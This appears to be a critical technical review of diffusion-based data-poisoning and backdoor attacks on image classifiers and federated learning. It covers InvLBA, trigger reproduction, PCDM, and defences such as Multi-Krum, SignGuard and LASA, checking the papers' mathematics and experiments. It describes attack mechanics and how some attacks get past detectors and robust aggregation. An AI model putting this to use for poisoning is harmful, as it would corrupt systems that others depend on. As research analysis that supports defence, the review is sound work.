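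With a modified trigger and training objective, the success rate rose to 46.5% and the FID improved to 25. The stripes reached 63.7% in the fine-tuning tests. These are meaningful backdoors, but Lu and colleagues made the triggers stronger on the test images than in the generator's training data, raising the limit for the COMBAT triggers from 10 brightness levels to 25. The results therefore don't show how well the fainter triggers would have worked.

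### Shifting the latent partway through generation

Xiang and colleagues added existing triggers to images after generating them, so denoising could not erase them, but the attacks still became weaker. Averaged over six small datasets, the COMBAT attack's success rate fell from 22.7% on natural photographs to 7.9% on generated images.

Their own method, InvLBA, makes the trigger part of the generation process. It encodes a photograph, adds noise up to an intermediate step, and changes the noisy latent:

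z′_t = (1 + a) · z_t + b.

Xiang and colleagues choose a and b in advance so that a surrogate classifier should assign the poisoned images to the attacker's class. They use the same a and b for every poisoned image, and a limit keeps the total change small. The remaining steps denoise the changed latent, and the decoder turns it into a picture.

Choosing when to apply the shift involves a compromise. At very high noise the picture has no settled content, so a shift could change what it shows. By an intermediate step the broad layout has emerged, so the shift is less likely to turn one object into another, and the remaining steps can blend it into plausible texture. Near the end, few steps remain to hide it. Xiang and colleagues give similar reasons but don't compare different steps. The nearest test comes from Aiken and colleagues, who placed a trigger in the noise at different stages. The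 trigger produced the magenta square much more often when placed in the first half or the middle of generation than near the end, where it largely failed. Their attack is different, so this supports the general idea that late changes have little influence, but not the particular step that Xiang and colleagues chose.

### What the error bound assumes

Xiang and colleagues use a measure they call adversarial perturbation sensitivity to explain why attacks on generated images are weaker. They add the trigger to images of the target class and record a clean classifier's average confidence in that class. A low value should help the attacker, because the classifier then has to rely on the trigger, as in the attack by Turner and colleagues.

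The measure, written S here, appears in a bound from earlier work:

E_trigger ≤ λ · O((L + R)/α + √(ln(1/q)/(Nα)) + S + τ + (λ − 1)/λ).

E_trigger is the expected loss on triggered images labeled as the attacker's class, so a small value means the attack succeeds. L is the victim's loss on the poisoned training data, R measures the flexibility of the victim's family of models, α is the poisoned share of the target class, and N is the number of training images. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − q − O(1/N).

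The other two terms come from assumptions about the trigger. The first is that a given trigger pattern is at most λ times as likely on images of other classes as on images of the target class. The second is that poisoning changes the classifier's response to the trigger alone and its response to an image containing the trigger by similar amounts, which differ by at most τ on average.

Xiang and colleagues argue that S is the only term that depends on whether the images are natural or generated. This is doubtful for triggers that vary with the image, such as COMBAT's, because λ and τ could also change. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a higher S weakens its guarantee but doesn't prove that the attack will do worse.

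The measurements give the explanation limited support:

| Images and attack | Sensitivity on ImageNet-10-S | Sensitivity on Pets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs, earlier attacks | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Generated images, earlier attacks | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Generated images, InvLBA | 0.38 | 0.23 |

On ImageNet-10-S, a set of 1,000 images from ten classes, sensitivity rises with generated images and falls again with InvLBA, which is consistent with the explanation. But InvLBA succeeded 72% of the time there, compared with 41% for COMBAT on natural photographs, even though InvLBA's sensitivity is higher. On the Pets dataset, COMBAT's success rate fell from 18% on natural images to 4% on generated ones, although sensitivity was almost the same for both. Something besides sensitivity must therefore affect the success rate, plausibly the reuse of one latent change in every image.

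A second theorem covers accuracy on ordinary images. It assumes that some version of the victim's model closely matches the surrogate on every image. Xiang and colleagues justify this by noting that neural networks can approximate almost any function. That shows suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that the victim's training will find them. In practice, accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

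### A gain of 46 points

Xiang and colleagues report that InvLBA improved attack success by an average of 46.43 percentage points. InvLBA averaged 71.74% over the six datasets, while the best earlier attack, Narcissus on natural photographs, averaged 25.31%. InvLBA's lead over the best rival on each dataset averages 38 points.

The comparison with natural photographs is uneven because all the attacks poisoned 20% of the target class, but augmentation made that class five times as large for InvLBA. On the sets with 100 photographs per class, InvLBA had about 100 poisoned images and Narcissus had 20. With the same augmentation, Narcissus succeeded 18.35% of the time on average, so InvLBA's lead is even larger when the numbers are equal. The small datasets also hurt the earlier methods. Narcissus succeeded 7% of the time on the reduced CIFAR-10, but 99% of the time when Lu and colleagues poisoned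 all the airplanes in the full dataset.

Because a and b are chosen to fool a surrogate, the altered test images might also fool a classifier trained without the poison. Xiang and colleagues don't report testing this, but their sensitivity figure is evidence against it. On ImageNet-10-S, a clean classifier's average confidence in the target class was only 0.38 even when the altered image really showed that class, so it is unlikely to have chosen that class for 72% of the altered images of other classes.

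The attack also worked on other networks, with success rates between 50% and 98%. In a user study, 20 people tried to pick the poisoned image out of groups of five and were wrong 80.2% of the time, almost exactly the 80% expected from guessing. But an attacker has to run the test image through the altered generation process to activate the backdoor, so InvLBA is unsuitable for attacks on a live camera.

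### Why denoising removes some triggers and reproduces others

Denoising can remove poison or amplify it, depending on the denoiser's training data. Purification normally uses a network trained on clean images, for which π is 0, so it removes the trigger pattern as noise. A poisoned generator has learned the pattern as part of the images. Zhou and colleagues found that DataElixir removed triggers, but not after they trained its denoiser on triggered images.

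Even a generator trained on triggered images reproduces some triggers badly, and research on copyright watermarks helps to explain which ones. An artist can add an invisible mark to pictures and later check whether a generator's output contains it. Adding such a mark is technically close to planting a trigger. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *DiffusionShield*, trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 images with these marks. The more similar the marks were from image to image, the more reliably the models reproduced them. This follows from the averaging in the training loss, which preserves a fixed pattern but tends to cancel out patterns that differ between images.

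Diffusion models can learn even faint marks from their training images. In *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, Ditria and Drummond (2023) added one smooth mark to the airplanes in CIFAR-10, changing the pixels by only a few brightness levels on average. A diffusion model trained from scratch reproduced the mark in the airplanes it generated. When only a fifth of the training airplanes carried the mark, the signal was weaker but still statistically clear. The weakest mark, on a single class out of 100, left no significant signal.

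These results match the order in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Regular stripes passed through the generator best, U-COMBAT did slightly better than the version that varies by image, and the fine Narcissus pattern lost the most. Compression and short fine-tuning make reproduction harder but don't rule it out. *HMARK* (2025) places watermarks in a diffusion model's internal features instead of in the pixels, and reports 98.57% detection accuracy on images from a model fine-tuned on marked pictures. *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (2025) tested several methods on Stable Diffusion and found that results varied by method and dataset.

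Some of the contradiction also comes from differences in what researchers measure. Pan and colleagues found that the number of images in which a detector recognised a trigger rose, while the attack success rate fell. That rate depends on whether a classifier learns the trigger well enough to react to the original pattern. Lu and colleagues report only the attack success rate, so their half-poisoned generators may have put the trigger on more than half of the airplanes and still produced a weaker backdoor.

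### Defences tested on generators and their users

Lu and colleagues tested two defences on classifiers trained with images from their fine-tuned generators. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, but no amount of pruning stopped the backdoor while keeping accuracy high. Neural Cleanse, which searches a model for a trigger, did not flag the classifiers. Neural Cleanse also missed the backdoors that Xiang and colleagues planted in three datasets. Their attack still worked more than half of the time after purification with DataElixir.

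Aiken and colleagues instead examined the generator with a defence called ELIJAH, which searches for a noise pattern that makes the generator produce the backdoored images, then retrains the generator to ignore that pattern. They counted a search as successful if the pattern it found produced the magenta square more often than ordinary noise did. At the best setting, 6 of 15 searches succeeded on CIFAR-10, 13 of 15 on the Canadian and American signs, and all 15 on the German signs.

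A victim could also look at the generated images. Aiken and colleagues chose a bright magenta square because it was easy to count, and they think subtler marks are possible. Lu and colleagues used faint triggers that would be harder to see, but they did not test any method of filtering the generated images before training. The detectors that worked better on Pan and colleagues' generated images would be an obvious first choice for such filtering.

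## Conditioning on a poisoning vector, 2026

Lu and colleagues put a trigger into a generator's training images and relied on the generator to reproduce it. Sun and colleagues instead start from clean images and corrupt the generation process. They published their method, the Poisoning-Oriented Conditional Diffusion Model (PCDM), in May 2026 as an untargeted attack on federated learning.

The attacker controls one or more clients and can change only their data. In most of the experiments, 100 clients split a standard training set, so a client with an equal share of CIFAR-10 has 500 images. Before federated training starts, a malicious client trains a small diffusion model on its own images and generates a poisoned set to replace them. It then takes part in training like an honest client, but with the poisoned set.

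Every poisoned sample in PCDM takes its label from a real sample, as in VagueGAN. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how VagueGAN replaces each real image with a vague one under the same label. VagueGAN keeps the images vague by limiting the discriminator during training, so the generator never has to imitate real data closely. PCDM, which has no discriminator, degrades its samples with a random "poisoning vector" and a small number of very large noise steps.

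### How PCDM makes a sample

The poisoning vector v is a list of numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ_v and standard deviation σ_v. A function r reshapes it to the dimensions of an image. During training, the client adds the reshaped vector to a real image, adds noise to the result and trains the network to predict the noise:

‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · (x_0 + r(v)) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t)‖².

This is the usual loss with x_0 + r(v) in place of x_0. Because the network is trained to predict only ε, it learns to treat the vector as part of the picture rather than as noise to remove. If the vector brightens the left half of every 7, the network learns that 7s are brighter on the left.

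Generation starts from pure noise and repeats the step

x_{t−1} = (x_t + r(v) − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t + r(v), t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z.

Here x_t appears only as part of x_t + r(v), so each step adds the vector to the current image and then applies the ordinary denoising step to the sum.

Denoising keeps the samples recognisable. The network has learned from real 7s, so every step moves the image towards the strokes of a 7, even after the vector has pushed it away. This effect is limited because the vector is applied again at every step, the steps are large, and the network has learned from only a few hundred images. Sun and colleagues point out that shorter training also makes the samples vaguer.

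According to the text, generation uses the label as a condition, but neither published formula includes the label as an input to the network. Without a label, a network that starts from random noise could produce a 7 for a sample labelled "1", and some of the damage would then come from ordinary mislabelling. The actual program presumably supplies the label.

Sun and colleagues call the poisoning vector "global", but they don't say whether the client draws it once or draws a new one for each image. They are also inconsistent about where it enters, since one formula adds it at full strength to the input of a convolutional layer inside the network, while the training loss adds it to the clean image. These details affect whether the theory applies.

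### Does the vector leave the noising unchanged?

Sun and colleagues claim that the vector has three properties. The first is that it does not affect the forward process. They conclude that the original data keeps its essential characteristics and that the samples stay authentic.

Sun and colleagues' proof closely follows Dhariwal and Nichol's proof for class labels, which works for any condition that does not affect the noise. Dhariwal and Nichol define the noise to be independent of the condition. Sun and colleagues instead try to derive this independence from the forward process being a Markov chain, meaning that each noisy image depends only on the one before. The Markov property does not guarantee it, because a chain can take an outside input at every step and still be a Markov chain once that input is fixed.

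Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *ShiftDDPMs*, built such a chain on purpose. They wanted the condition to act throughout the noising, because in an ordinary model it matters only for part of the way. In their test on handwritten digits, the class label determined which digit appeared only if the network received it between about steps 600 and 400 of the 1,000. Their forward process therefore moves the noisy image by an amount s_t that depends on the condition:

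x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + s_t + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

PCDM's training formula has this form, with s_t = √ᾱ_t · r(v). For a given image, the vector moves the average of x_t by s_t, and this shift fades at the same rate as the image. The forward process therefore depends on the vector, so the assumption behind the proof fails.

The failure occurs only at the first step, where the noisy image x_1 has mean √(1 − β_1) · (x_0 + r(v)). One could make the theorem apply by treating x_0 + r(v) as the original data, since this altered image is noised in the standard way. But the model would then learn to generate altered images, and the theorem would not establish whether they still resemble the real ones.

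Zhang and colleagues also worked out how the reverse process has to change to match a shifted forward process. Each step needs the correction

s_{t−1} − s_t / √(1 − β_t), with s_0 = 0.

For PCDM's shift, this is zero at every step except the last, where it equals −r(v). A client could generate normal pictures by running the ordinary reverse process and subtracting the vector once at the end, or pictures containing the vector by skipping the subtraction. PCDM instead adds the whole vector at every step. The mismatch with the training images is greatest at high noise, where they contained almost none of the vector.

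A technique called offset noise raised a similar problem for ordinary image generators. Standard models struggle to make pictures that are very dark or very bright all over, and offset noise helps by adding a random brightness to the training noise. In *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models*, Kutsuna (2024) points out that this changes the loss without specifying the corresponding forward and reverse processes. Kutsuna then constructs a consistent version, which adds a random vector at every forward step and starts generation from noise centred on that vector.

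A diffusion model with an added vector can therefore be theoretically sound, but only if the two processes match. Offset noise also differs from PCDM in that its training target includes the offset. Its network learns to remove the offset, while PCDM's network learns to keep the vector.

### The "adversarial gradient"

The second claimed property explains how the vector is supposed to steer generation. Sun and colleagues split the score with Bayes' rule, as in classifier guidance, and call the guiding term, ∇ log p(v | x_t), the adversarial gradient. The split is correct for any condition, but the guiding term is zero if v is random and the noising does not depend on it.

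Sadat and colleagues rely on this fact to get unconditional predictions. They found that a vector of Gaussian noise, scaled to match the real conditions, worked about as well as a random label. The harmless input in their method is therefore much like the input that is supposed to make PCDM's samples harmful.

For a randomly drawn vector, the first two properties can't both hold in any useful sense:

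- If the vector leaves the noising unchanged, the adversarial gradient is zero.
- If the client adds a new vector to each training image, every noisy image contains a faint copy of its vector. The gradient is then generally not zero, but the noising has changed.
- If the client adds the same vector to every training image, the noising changes but the gradient is zero again, because an image can't reveal anything about a vector that never varies.

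Both properties could hold for a condition related to the images, such as the label "7", but a list of random numbers has no such relation.

PCDM's formulas never compute the gradient, even where it is not zero. The network receives the shifted noisy image and the step number, but not the vector v as a separate input, so it learns the score for the whole mixture of shifted images, not for a particular v. The vector affects the sample only because the client adds it to the image at each step.

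The word "adversarial" is also too strong. The gradient would point towards images from which v is easier to guess. It contains no information about a classifier or its mistakes. In the methods of Souri and colleagues and Muñoz-González and colleagues, by contrast, a term in the generator's loss or guidance rewards damage to a surrogate classifier. PCDM has no such term and no surrogate model, so nothing in its equations favours harmful vectors over harmless ones.

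### How much of the vector reaches the finished image

Without the gradient, the explanation must be the repeated addition of the vector and the coarse denoising. Sun and colleagues do not calculate how much of the vector remains after the network's corrections to the image, but a simplified case gives some idea.

Take a single pixel whose brightness across the training images follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and suppose that the network predicts the noise as well as possible. The vector added at step t then changes the finished pixel by

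√ᾱ_t · s² / (ᾱ_t · s² + 1 − ᾱ_t)

times the vector's own value at that pixel. These contributions add up over the steps. The table gives the total for 96 steps with β = 0.1, on the usual brightness scale from −1 to 1.

| Standard deviation of the pixel, s | Total change, as a multiple of the vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 18 |

If a pixel has the same value in every training image, the network removes the vector completely. If a pixel varies a lot, a brighter value is plausible, so the network leaves much of each addition in place and the total grows to many times the original vector.

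Pixels in real images are not independent or normally distributed, and their values are bounded, but the same reasoning should apply to patterns across an image. Photographs vary widely in overall brightness, so a vector that brightens everything should strongly affect the output. They rarely contain a fine checkerboard, so a denoiser should remove most of a vector that looks like one. The mean μ_v shifts all the vector's numbers together, so it should mainly affect brightness, while σ_v makes the numbers differ from one another.

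This also explains how the samples can be both damaged and recognisable. The network can keep a change in brightness and still restore the strokes that make a digit a 7. The calculation does not measure how much such a change harms a classifier.

### The missing random term

The third property describes how the mean and the spread of the vector affect the result. Sun and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near one point by adding terms of increasing order. Write x for the image that PCDM would generate without a vector. The expansion is

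x_p ≈ x + J·v + ½ · vᵀHv,

where x_p is the poisoned image, J measures its direct response to a small vector, and H measures how that response changes as the vector grows. From this they arrive at

x_p ≈ x + J·μ_v + ½ · σ_v² · zᵀHz,

with z drawn from a standard Gaussian. They conclude that the mean acts at first order and biases the samples, while the spread acts at second order and makes them vary.

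A Gaussian vector with that mean and spread is v = μ_v + σ_v · z. Putting this into the expansion gives

x_p ≈ x + J·μ_v + σ_v · J·z + ½ · μ_vᵀHμ_v + σ_v · μ_vᵀHz + ½ · σ_v² · zᵀHz.

Three terms are missing from the published result. The most important is σ_v · J·z, a random first-order term that usually causes most of the variation between samples when the vectors are small.

For example, suppose the brightness of one pixel changes by 2v + v², where v is a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The published formula would drop the first-order term, which varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.2, and keep the second-order term, which averages just 0.01.

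The formula is more accurate for the average over many samples. The first-order random term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it cancels out, and the spread then affects the average only at second order. But Sun and colleagues use the second-order term to explain the diversity of the samples, and it explains little of that. They also write, just before dropping the first-order term, that this term dominates when σ_v is small.

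The corrected expansion supports the idea that the mean shifts the samples and the spread makes them differ, if the client draws new vectors. With a single fixed vector, the mean and the spread both shift every sample in the same way, and the samples differ only because of the random starting noise and the noise added during generation. The expansion applies only to small vectors, and it describes the images, not the accuracy of a model trained on them.

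### Fewer and larger noise steps

PCDM also uses what Sun and colleagues call jumping diffusion, which multiplies the noise variance at each step by a factor e_t and reduces the number of steps from T to a much smaller T̂. This reduces computation enough for a weak device to run the attack. It also makes the samples worse, which suits an attacker who wants poor training data.

*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* explains why large steps cause problems for a model that draws each less noisy image from a single Gaussian. After a large step, the same noisy image might have come from a 7 or a 1, so the true distribution has two separate peaks. A single Gaussian has to cover both, so many of its samples fall between them and blend the two digits. The 2021 study replaces the Gaussian, which PCDM keeps, with a GAN that can represent several peaks, and gets good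 images in as few as two steps.

Using fewer steps does not always reduce image quality much. When Dhariwal and Nichol cut the number of steps from 1,000 to 250 for bedroom images, the FID rose only from 1.90 to 2.31, and distributing the 250 steps better lowered it to 2.02. PCDM uses far fewer steps, so a larger loss of quality is plausible, but its size would have to be measured.

Sun and colleagues explain the coarse schedule in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They say that large steps upset the balance between the forward and reverse processes, so the network denoises badly and harmful features survive. They also say that a condition on the total noise keeps the process smooth and learnable, so the data's core features survive. Both explanations could be partly true, but the condition does not guarantee what Sun and colleagues claim.

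### An estimate off by a factor of two

Generation starts from pure noise, so the last forward step should leave almost nothing of the image. Sun and colleagues estimate that with the standard 1,000 steps ᾱ falls to about e⁻⁵, or 0.007. Their calculation gives √ᾱ instead, because it takes the square root of each factor 1 − β before multiplying, so ᾱ is about e⁻¹⁰. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, list the exact value of √ᾱ as 0.006353, which makes ᾱ about 0.00004.

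The slip matters because Sun and colleagues then use e⁻⁵ as the target for a coarse schedule, this time without the square root. With β = 0.1 at every step, ᾱ is 0.9 to the power of the number of steps, and it reaches e⁻⁵ after about 48. To get down to the standard schedule's ᾱ takes about 96:

ln(0.00004036) / ln(0.9) ≈ 96.

The table compares these schedules with the one that Stable Diffusion used.

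| Schedule | Signal fraction ᾱ at the last step | Image scaled by √ᾱ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0.006 |
| β = 0.1, 48 steps | 0.0064 | 0.080 |
| β = 0.1, 96 steps | 0.00004 | 0.006 |
| Stable Diffusion, 1,000 steps | 0.0047 | 0.068 |

After 48 steps, 8% of the image's brightness values remain, compared with 6.8% in Stable Diffusion. Lin, Liu and colleagues found that even 6.8% causes a visible fault. The overall brightness is still detectable through the noise, so the network learns to rely on it. Generation starts from pure noise, whose average is close to zero, so the network produces pictures of medium brightness even when the caption describes a solid black one. In PCDM, the vector also changes the brightness, so its effect would mix with this fault. A 48-step schedule could still make usable poison, but it does not match the standard one.

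### Equal sums do not mean equal noise

Sun and colleagues also require the β values of the short schedule to have the same sum as those of the long one. They present the two schedules as theoretically equivalent under this condition, but the signal fraction is a product of the factors 1 − β, and equal sums of β do not guarantee equal products.

Suppose the long schedule has two steps with β = 0.4, and the short one replaces them with a single step of β = 0.8. Both add up to 0.8, but the signal fractions are

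(1 − 0.4) · (1 − 0.4) = 0.36 for two steps, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 for one.

The single step leaves barely more than half as much signal. With small steps the rule works well. Two steps of 0.01 leave 0.9801, and one step of 0.02 leaves 0.98. In general, for any two steps a and b,

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − (a + b) + ab,

so merging them by adding their β values always removes too much signal, and the error ab matters only when both steps are large. PCDM relies on large steps, which is where the approximation is worst. An exact match for the two steps of 0.4 would be a single step of 0.64.

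The rule also conflicts with the estimate of 48 steps, which Sun and colleagues derive from e⁻⁵. The β values of the standard schedule add up to about 10, so a schedule with β = 0.1 would need about 100 steps to reach the same total. That is about twice their estimate and close to the correct 96, because steps of 0.1 are still fairly small.

Their formula for the number of steps, T̂ = T/ē, where ē is the average of the factors e_t, has a further problem. If their equations are read literally, the short schedule uses the first T̂ values of the original list, which are the smallest on the standard schedule because β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. With ē = 10 and T̂ = 100, the enlarged values add up to only about 1.1 instead of 10, and a third of the signal fraction remains at the end. The formula works if the client first spreads the original range of β values over the 100 steps and then multiplies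 them all by the same factor. Sun and colleagues may have done this, but their equations do not include the spreading step.

### Which claims rest on experiment

Sun and colleagues' equations do not contain the theoretical guarantees on attack performance that they claim for their method. They write the attack as an optimisation problem in which the client should reduce the shared model's accuracy as much as possible while keeping its updates within a limit on how unusual they look. But neither the accuracy nor the limit appears in the training loss or the generation step, so PCDM does not solve that problem. It generates degraded images, and the researchers then measure the images' effects.

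The Bayes split holds for any condition, and the invariance proof holds for conditions that do not alter the noising. PCDM's vector alters the noising, so the proof does not cover that vector. Larger steps allow shorter schedules but make the usual Gaussian step less accurate. The corrected Taylor expansion shows how a small vector would change the samples. None of this implies that a classifier trained on those samples will do worse, or that its weights will look like an honest client's.

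Those claims depend on experiments that compare three generators: a standard diffusion model, PCDM without the vector, and the complete PCDM. Comparing the last two can show what the vector adds to a coarse schedule. Testing a fourth generator, with the vector and a standard schedule, would show whether the vector does harm without coarse denoising. Adding the same vector directly to the client's real images would show whether the attack needs a diffusion model.

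## What the 2026 federated experiments show

Sun and colleagues tested PCDM on a simulated network of 100 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked 20 clients at random, and each made five training passes through its own data. Up to 30 clients were malicious. When 30 were malicious, a round included six of them on average and usually between four and eight, so the damage varied from round to round.

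Most tests used four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The researchers either shuffled the data and split it evenly among clients or gave each client a random, uneven mix of classes. The uneven split is closer to real federated learning.

They also used VRAI, a set of 66,113 vehicle images in seven classes. VRAI comes from research on recognising vehicles in aerial photographs, although they call it a wireless-specific dataset. The network was again simulated. Accuracy on VRAI fell as the malicious share rose from 10% to 30%, whichever aggregation method the server used.

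### How much accuracy fell

The table gives the shared model's test accuracy, in percent, with 30% malicious clients and no defence. Heavy noise means random noise added directly to the malicious clients' real images.

| Dataset | Split | No attack | Label flipping | Heavy noise | VagueGAN | PCDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even | 98.7 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Even | 88.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 84.2 |
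| CIFAR-10 | Even | 76.3 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Even | 55.7 | 46.7 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| MNIST | Uneven | 98.4 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 96.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Uneven | 87.3 | 84.4 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 73.6 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uneven | 53.4 | 41.4 | 43.0 | 35.1 | 37.2 |

PCDM does real damage, especially on CIFAR-100, but its lead over VagueGAN is small. On evenly split CIFAR-10, the lead is 0.2 points, or about 20 of the 10,000 test images. Heavy noise, which needs no generator, comes within 1.4 points of PCDM on the same data.

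PCDM reduced accuracy more than VagueGAN in 25 of the 32 combinations of dataset, split and malicious share, tied in two and reduced it less in five, four of them on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 with 20% malicious clients and an even split, for example, VagueGAN cut accuracy to 42.4% and PCDM to 44.7%. Averaged over the eight CIFAR-100 settings, the two attacks are within 0.1 points of each other. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that PCDM is consistently more effective than its rivals, particularly on complex tasks such as CIFAR-100.

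On evenly split CIFAR-100, the lead also alternates as the malicious share rises. VagueGAN is ahead at 5% and 20%, and PCDM at 10% and 30%. This looks like chance variation of about two points, but Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so there is no direct way to check.

### Rival scores from an earlier study

A more serious problem with the comparison is that Sun and colleagues had already published the same table, without the PCDM rows and with one more decimal place, in their 2024 study of VagueGAN. The scores for all six rival attacks and for no attack match after rounding. But the 2024 study describes 60 clients, with ten chosen per round, and averages over ten runs, while the 2026 study describes 100 clients, with 20 chosen per round. The 2026 study also says that every method used the same data split and random seeds.

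The two descriptions can't both be right for the same numbers. If the rival scores come from the older set-up and only PCDM ran on the new one, the table compares attacks on two different networks, and that difference could easily account for a lead of half a point. If PCDM also ran on the older set-up, the comparison is fair, but the description of PCDM's set-up is wrong.

The 2024 study also shows that label flipping was a weak baseline. On the ten-class datasets, its malicious clients only relabelled class 6 as class 0, which changes about a tenth of their data, whereas VagueGAN and PCDM replace every image. An attacker could flip every label, but neither study tests that.

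The share of malicious clients, 30%, is also high. That is 30 clients in a simulation, but it would be 300,000 in a service with a million phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critical study of untargeted poisoning in production federated learning, describes the threat as coming from a small fraction of clients. When 5% of clients were malicious, PCDM lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on evenly split CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 points on MNIST.

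### Three ways to combine updates more safely

A server can replace the plain average with a rule that ignores or limits suspicious updates. Papers on such rules call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine". *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) describes an early one, Krum, which trusts updates that have many close neighbours. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the score of update i as

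s_i = 1/(n − f) · Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²,

where n is the number of updates, f is the number of malicious ones the server expects, and the sum runs over the n − f updates closest to w_i, including w_i itself. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, so it throws away less of the honest clients' work.

Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that Multi-Krum limits the harm attackers can do. The limit is proportional to how much honest updates differ from one another. When six of 20 updates are malicious and Multi-Krum averages the best 14, their formulas put the worst-case error between 1.7 and 2.8 times the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. The limit is loose, and it gets looser in absolute terms when the clients' data are uneven.

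An update's distance from the average does not always reveal whether it is malicious. In *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) analyse an attack that shifts every number in an update by a small fraction of its normal variation. The altered update can lie closer to the average than some honest updates, even though many of its numbers have changed sign. Their defence, SignGuard, therefore discards updates of unusually large or small magnitude, groups the rest by their proportions of positive, negative and zero numbers, and averages the largest group.

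*Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) introduces LASA, a method that filters client updates layer by layer. LASA first sets the smallest-magnitude values in each update to zero. For each layer of the network, it then drops any client's version whose size or balance of positive and negative values is too far from the median. That client's other layers can still be used.

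### Did PCDM defeat them?

Sun and colleagues tested these rules on a larger network, ResNet-18, and concluded that PCDM is a substantial threat to all of them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Rule | No attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious | Points lost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain average | 90.25 | 88.79 | 87.61 | 84.73 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 83.51 | 83.40 | 83.11 | 82.79 | 0.7 |
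| CIFAR-10 | SignGuard | 89.90 | 87.69 | 87.30 | 85.32 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LASA | 91.95 | 89.54 | 88.82 | 85.84 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain average | 65.99 | 63.59 | 60.73 | 55.26 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-Krum | 52.66 | 52.38 | 51.69 | 50.68 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SignGuard | 63.64 | 61.73 | 60.89 | 56.83 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LASA | 63.96 | 63.23 | 62.79 | 61.15 | 2.8 |

The claim is well supported for SignGuard, which barely helped on CIFAR-10 and prevented only about a third of the loss on CIFAR-100. It also holds for LASA on CIFAR-10. Xu, Zhang and Hu tested LASA on that dataset against eight other attacks, with 25% malicious clients, and it lost at most 2.3 points. It lost 3.1 points against PCDM, even though only 20% of the clients were malicious.

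On CIFAR-100 the claim fails for LASA, which kept accuracy at 61.15% where the plain average fell to 55.26%.

The attack barely lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy, but that accuracy started almost seven points below the plain average's on CIFAR-10 and 13 points below on CIFAR-100. A server that used Multi-Krum would lose more accuracy from the defence than from PCDM. The version tested may explain the low starting accuracy. Xu, Huang and colleagues found that Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Xu, Zhang and Hu, who describe Multi-Krum as selecting a single model, got 84.73% and 52.71% on the two datasets, close to the figures in the table. If Sun and colleagues also kept only one update per round, they tested Krum rather than Multi-Krum, and a version that averaged 14 updates might have started much higher.

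The small losses under Multi-Krum are also evidence against PCDM's stealth. If the malicious updates had looked just like honest ones, the rule would have picked them about 30% of the time, and the damage should have been similar to that under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, the damage was about an eighth as large. The most likely explanation is that the malicious updates were further from their neighbours than honest ones were, so the rule mostly left them out.

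Sun and colleagues tested only PCDM against these rules, not VagueGAN or plain noise, so the results don't show that diffusion makes an attack better at getting past them.

### Finding the malicious clients

A server can also try to identify malicious clients and exclude them. Sun and colleagues compared eight detectors on seven attacks, all on Fashion-MNIST, and gave each detector a score:

score = 100 · (0.6 · recall + 0.4 · (1 − false positive rate)).

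Recall is the share of poisoned models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest models that it flags. A detector that flags no models scores 40, and one that flags every model scores 60. A detector that flags a quarter of the poisoned models and no honest ones scores 55, below the one that flags every model. The study also plots recall and the raw counts, which are easier to interpret.

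The detectors did well against label flipping, less well against noise and worst against generated data. The Model Consistency-Based Defense, which the group designed after studying VagueGAN, was among the better detectors against VagueGAN and noise but largely failed to detect PCDM. This is the best evidence that diffusion solved the sameness problem, though it comes from one dataset of small grayscale images.

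Sun and colleagues plot each client's update as a dot. Under label flipping, the malicious clients' dots form a separate cluster. VagueGAN's dots fall among the honest ones but are bunched more tightly, while PCDM's are spread out like the honest ones. From these plots and the detectors' failure to catch PCDM, they conclude that its updates are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones.

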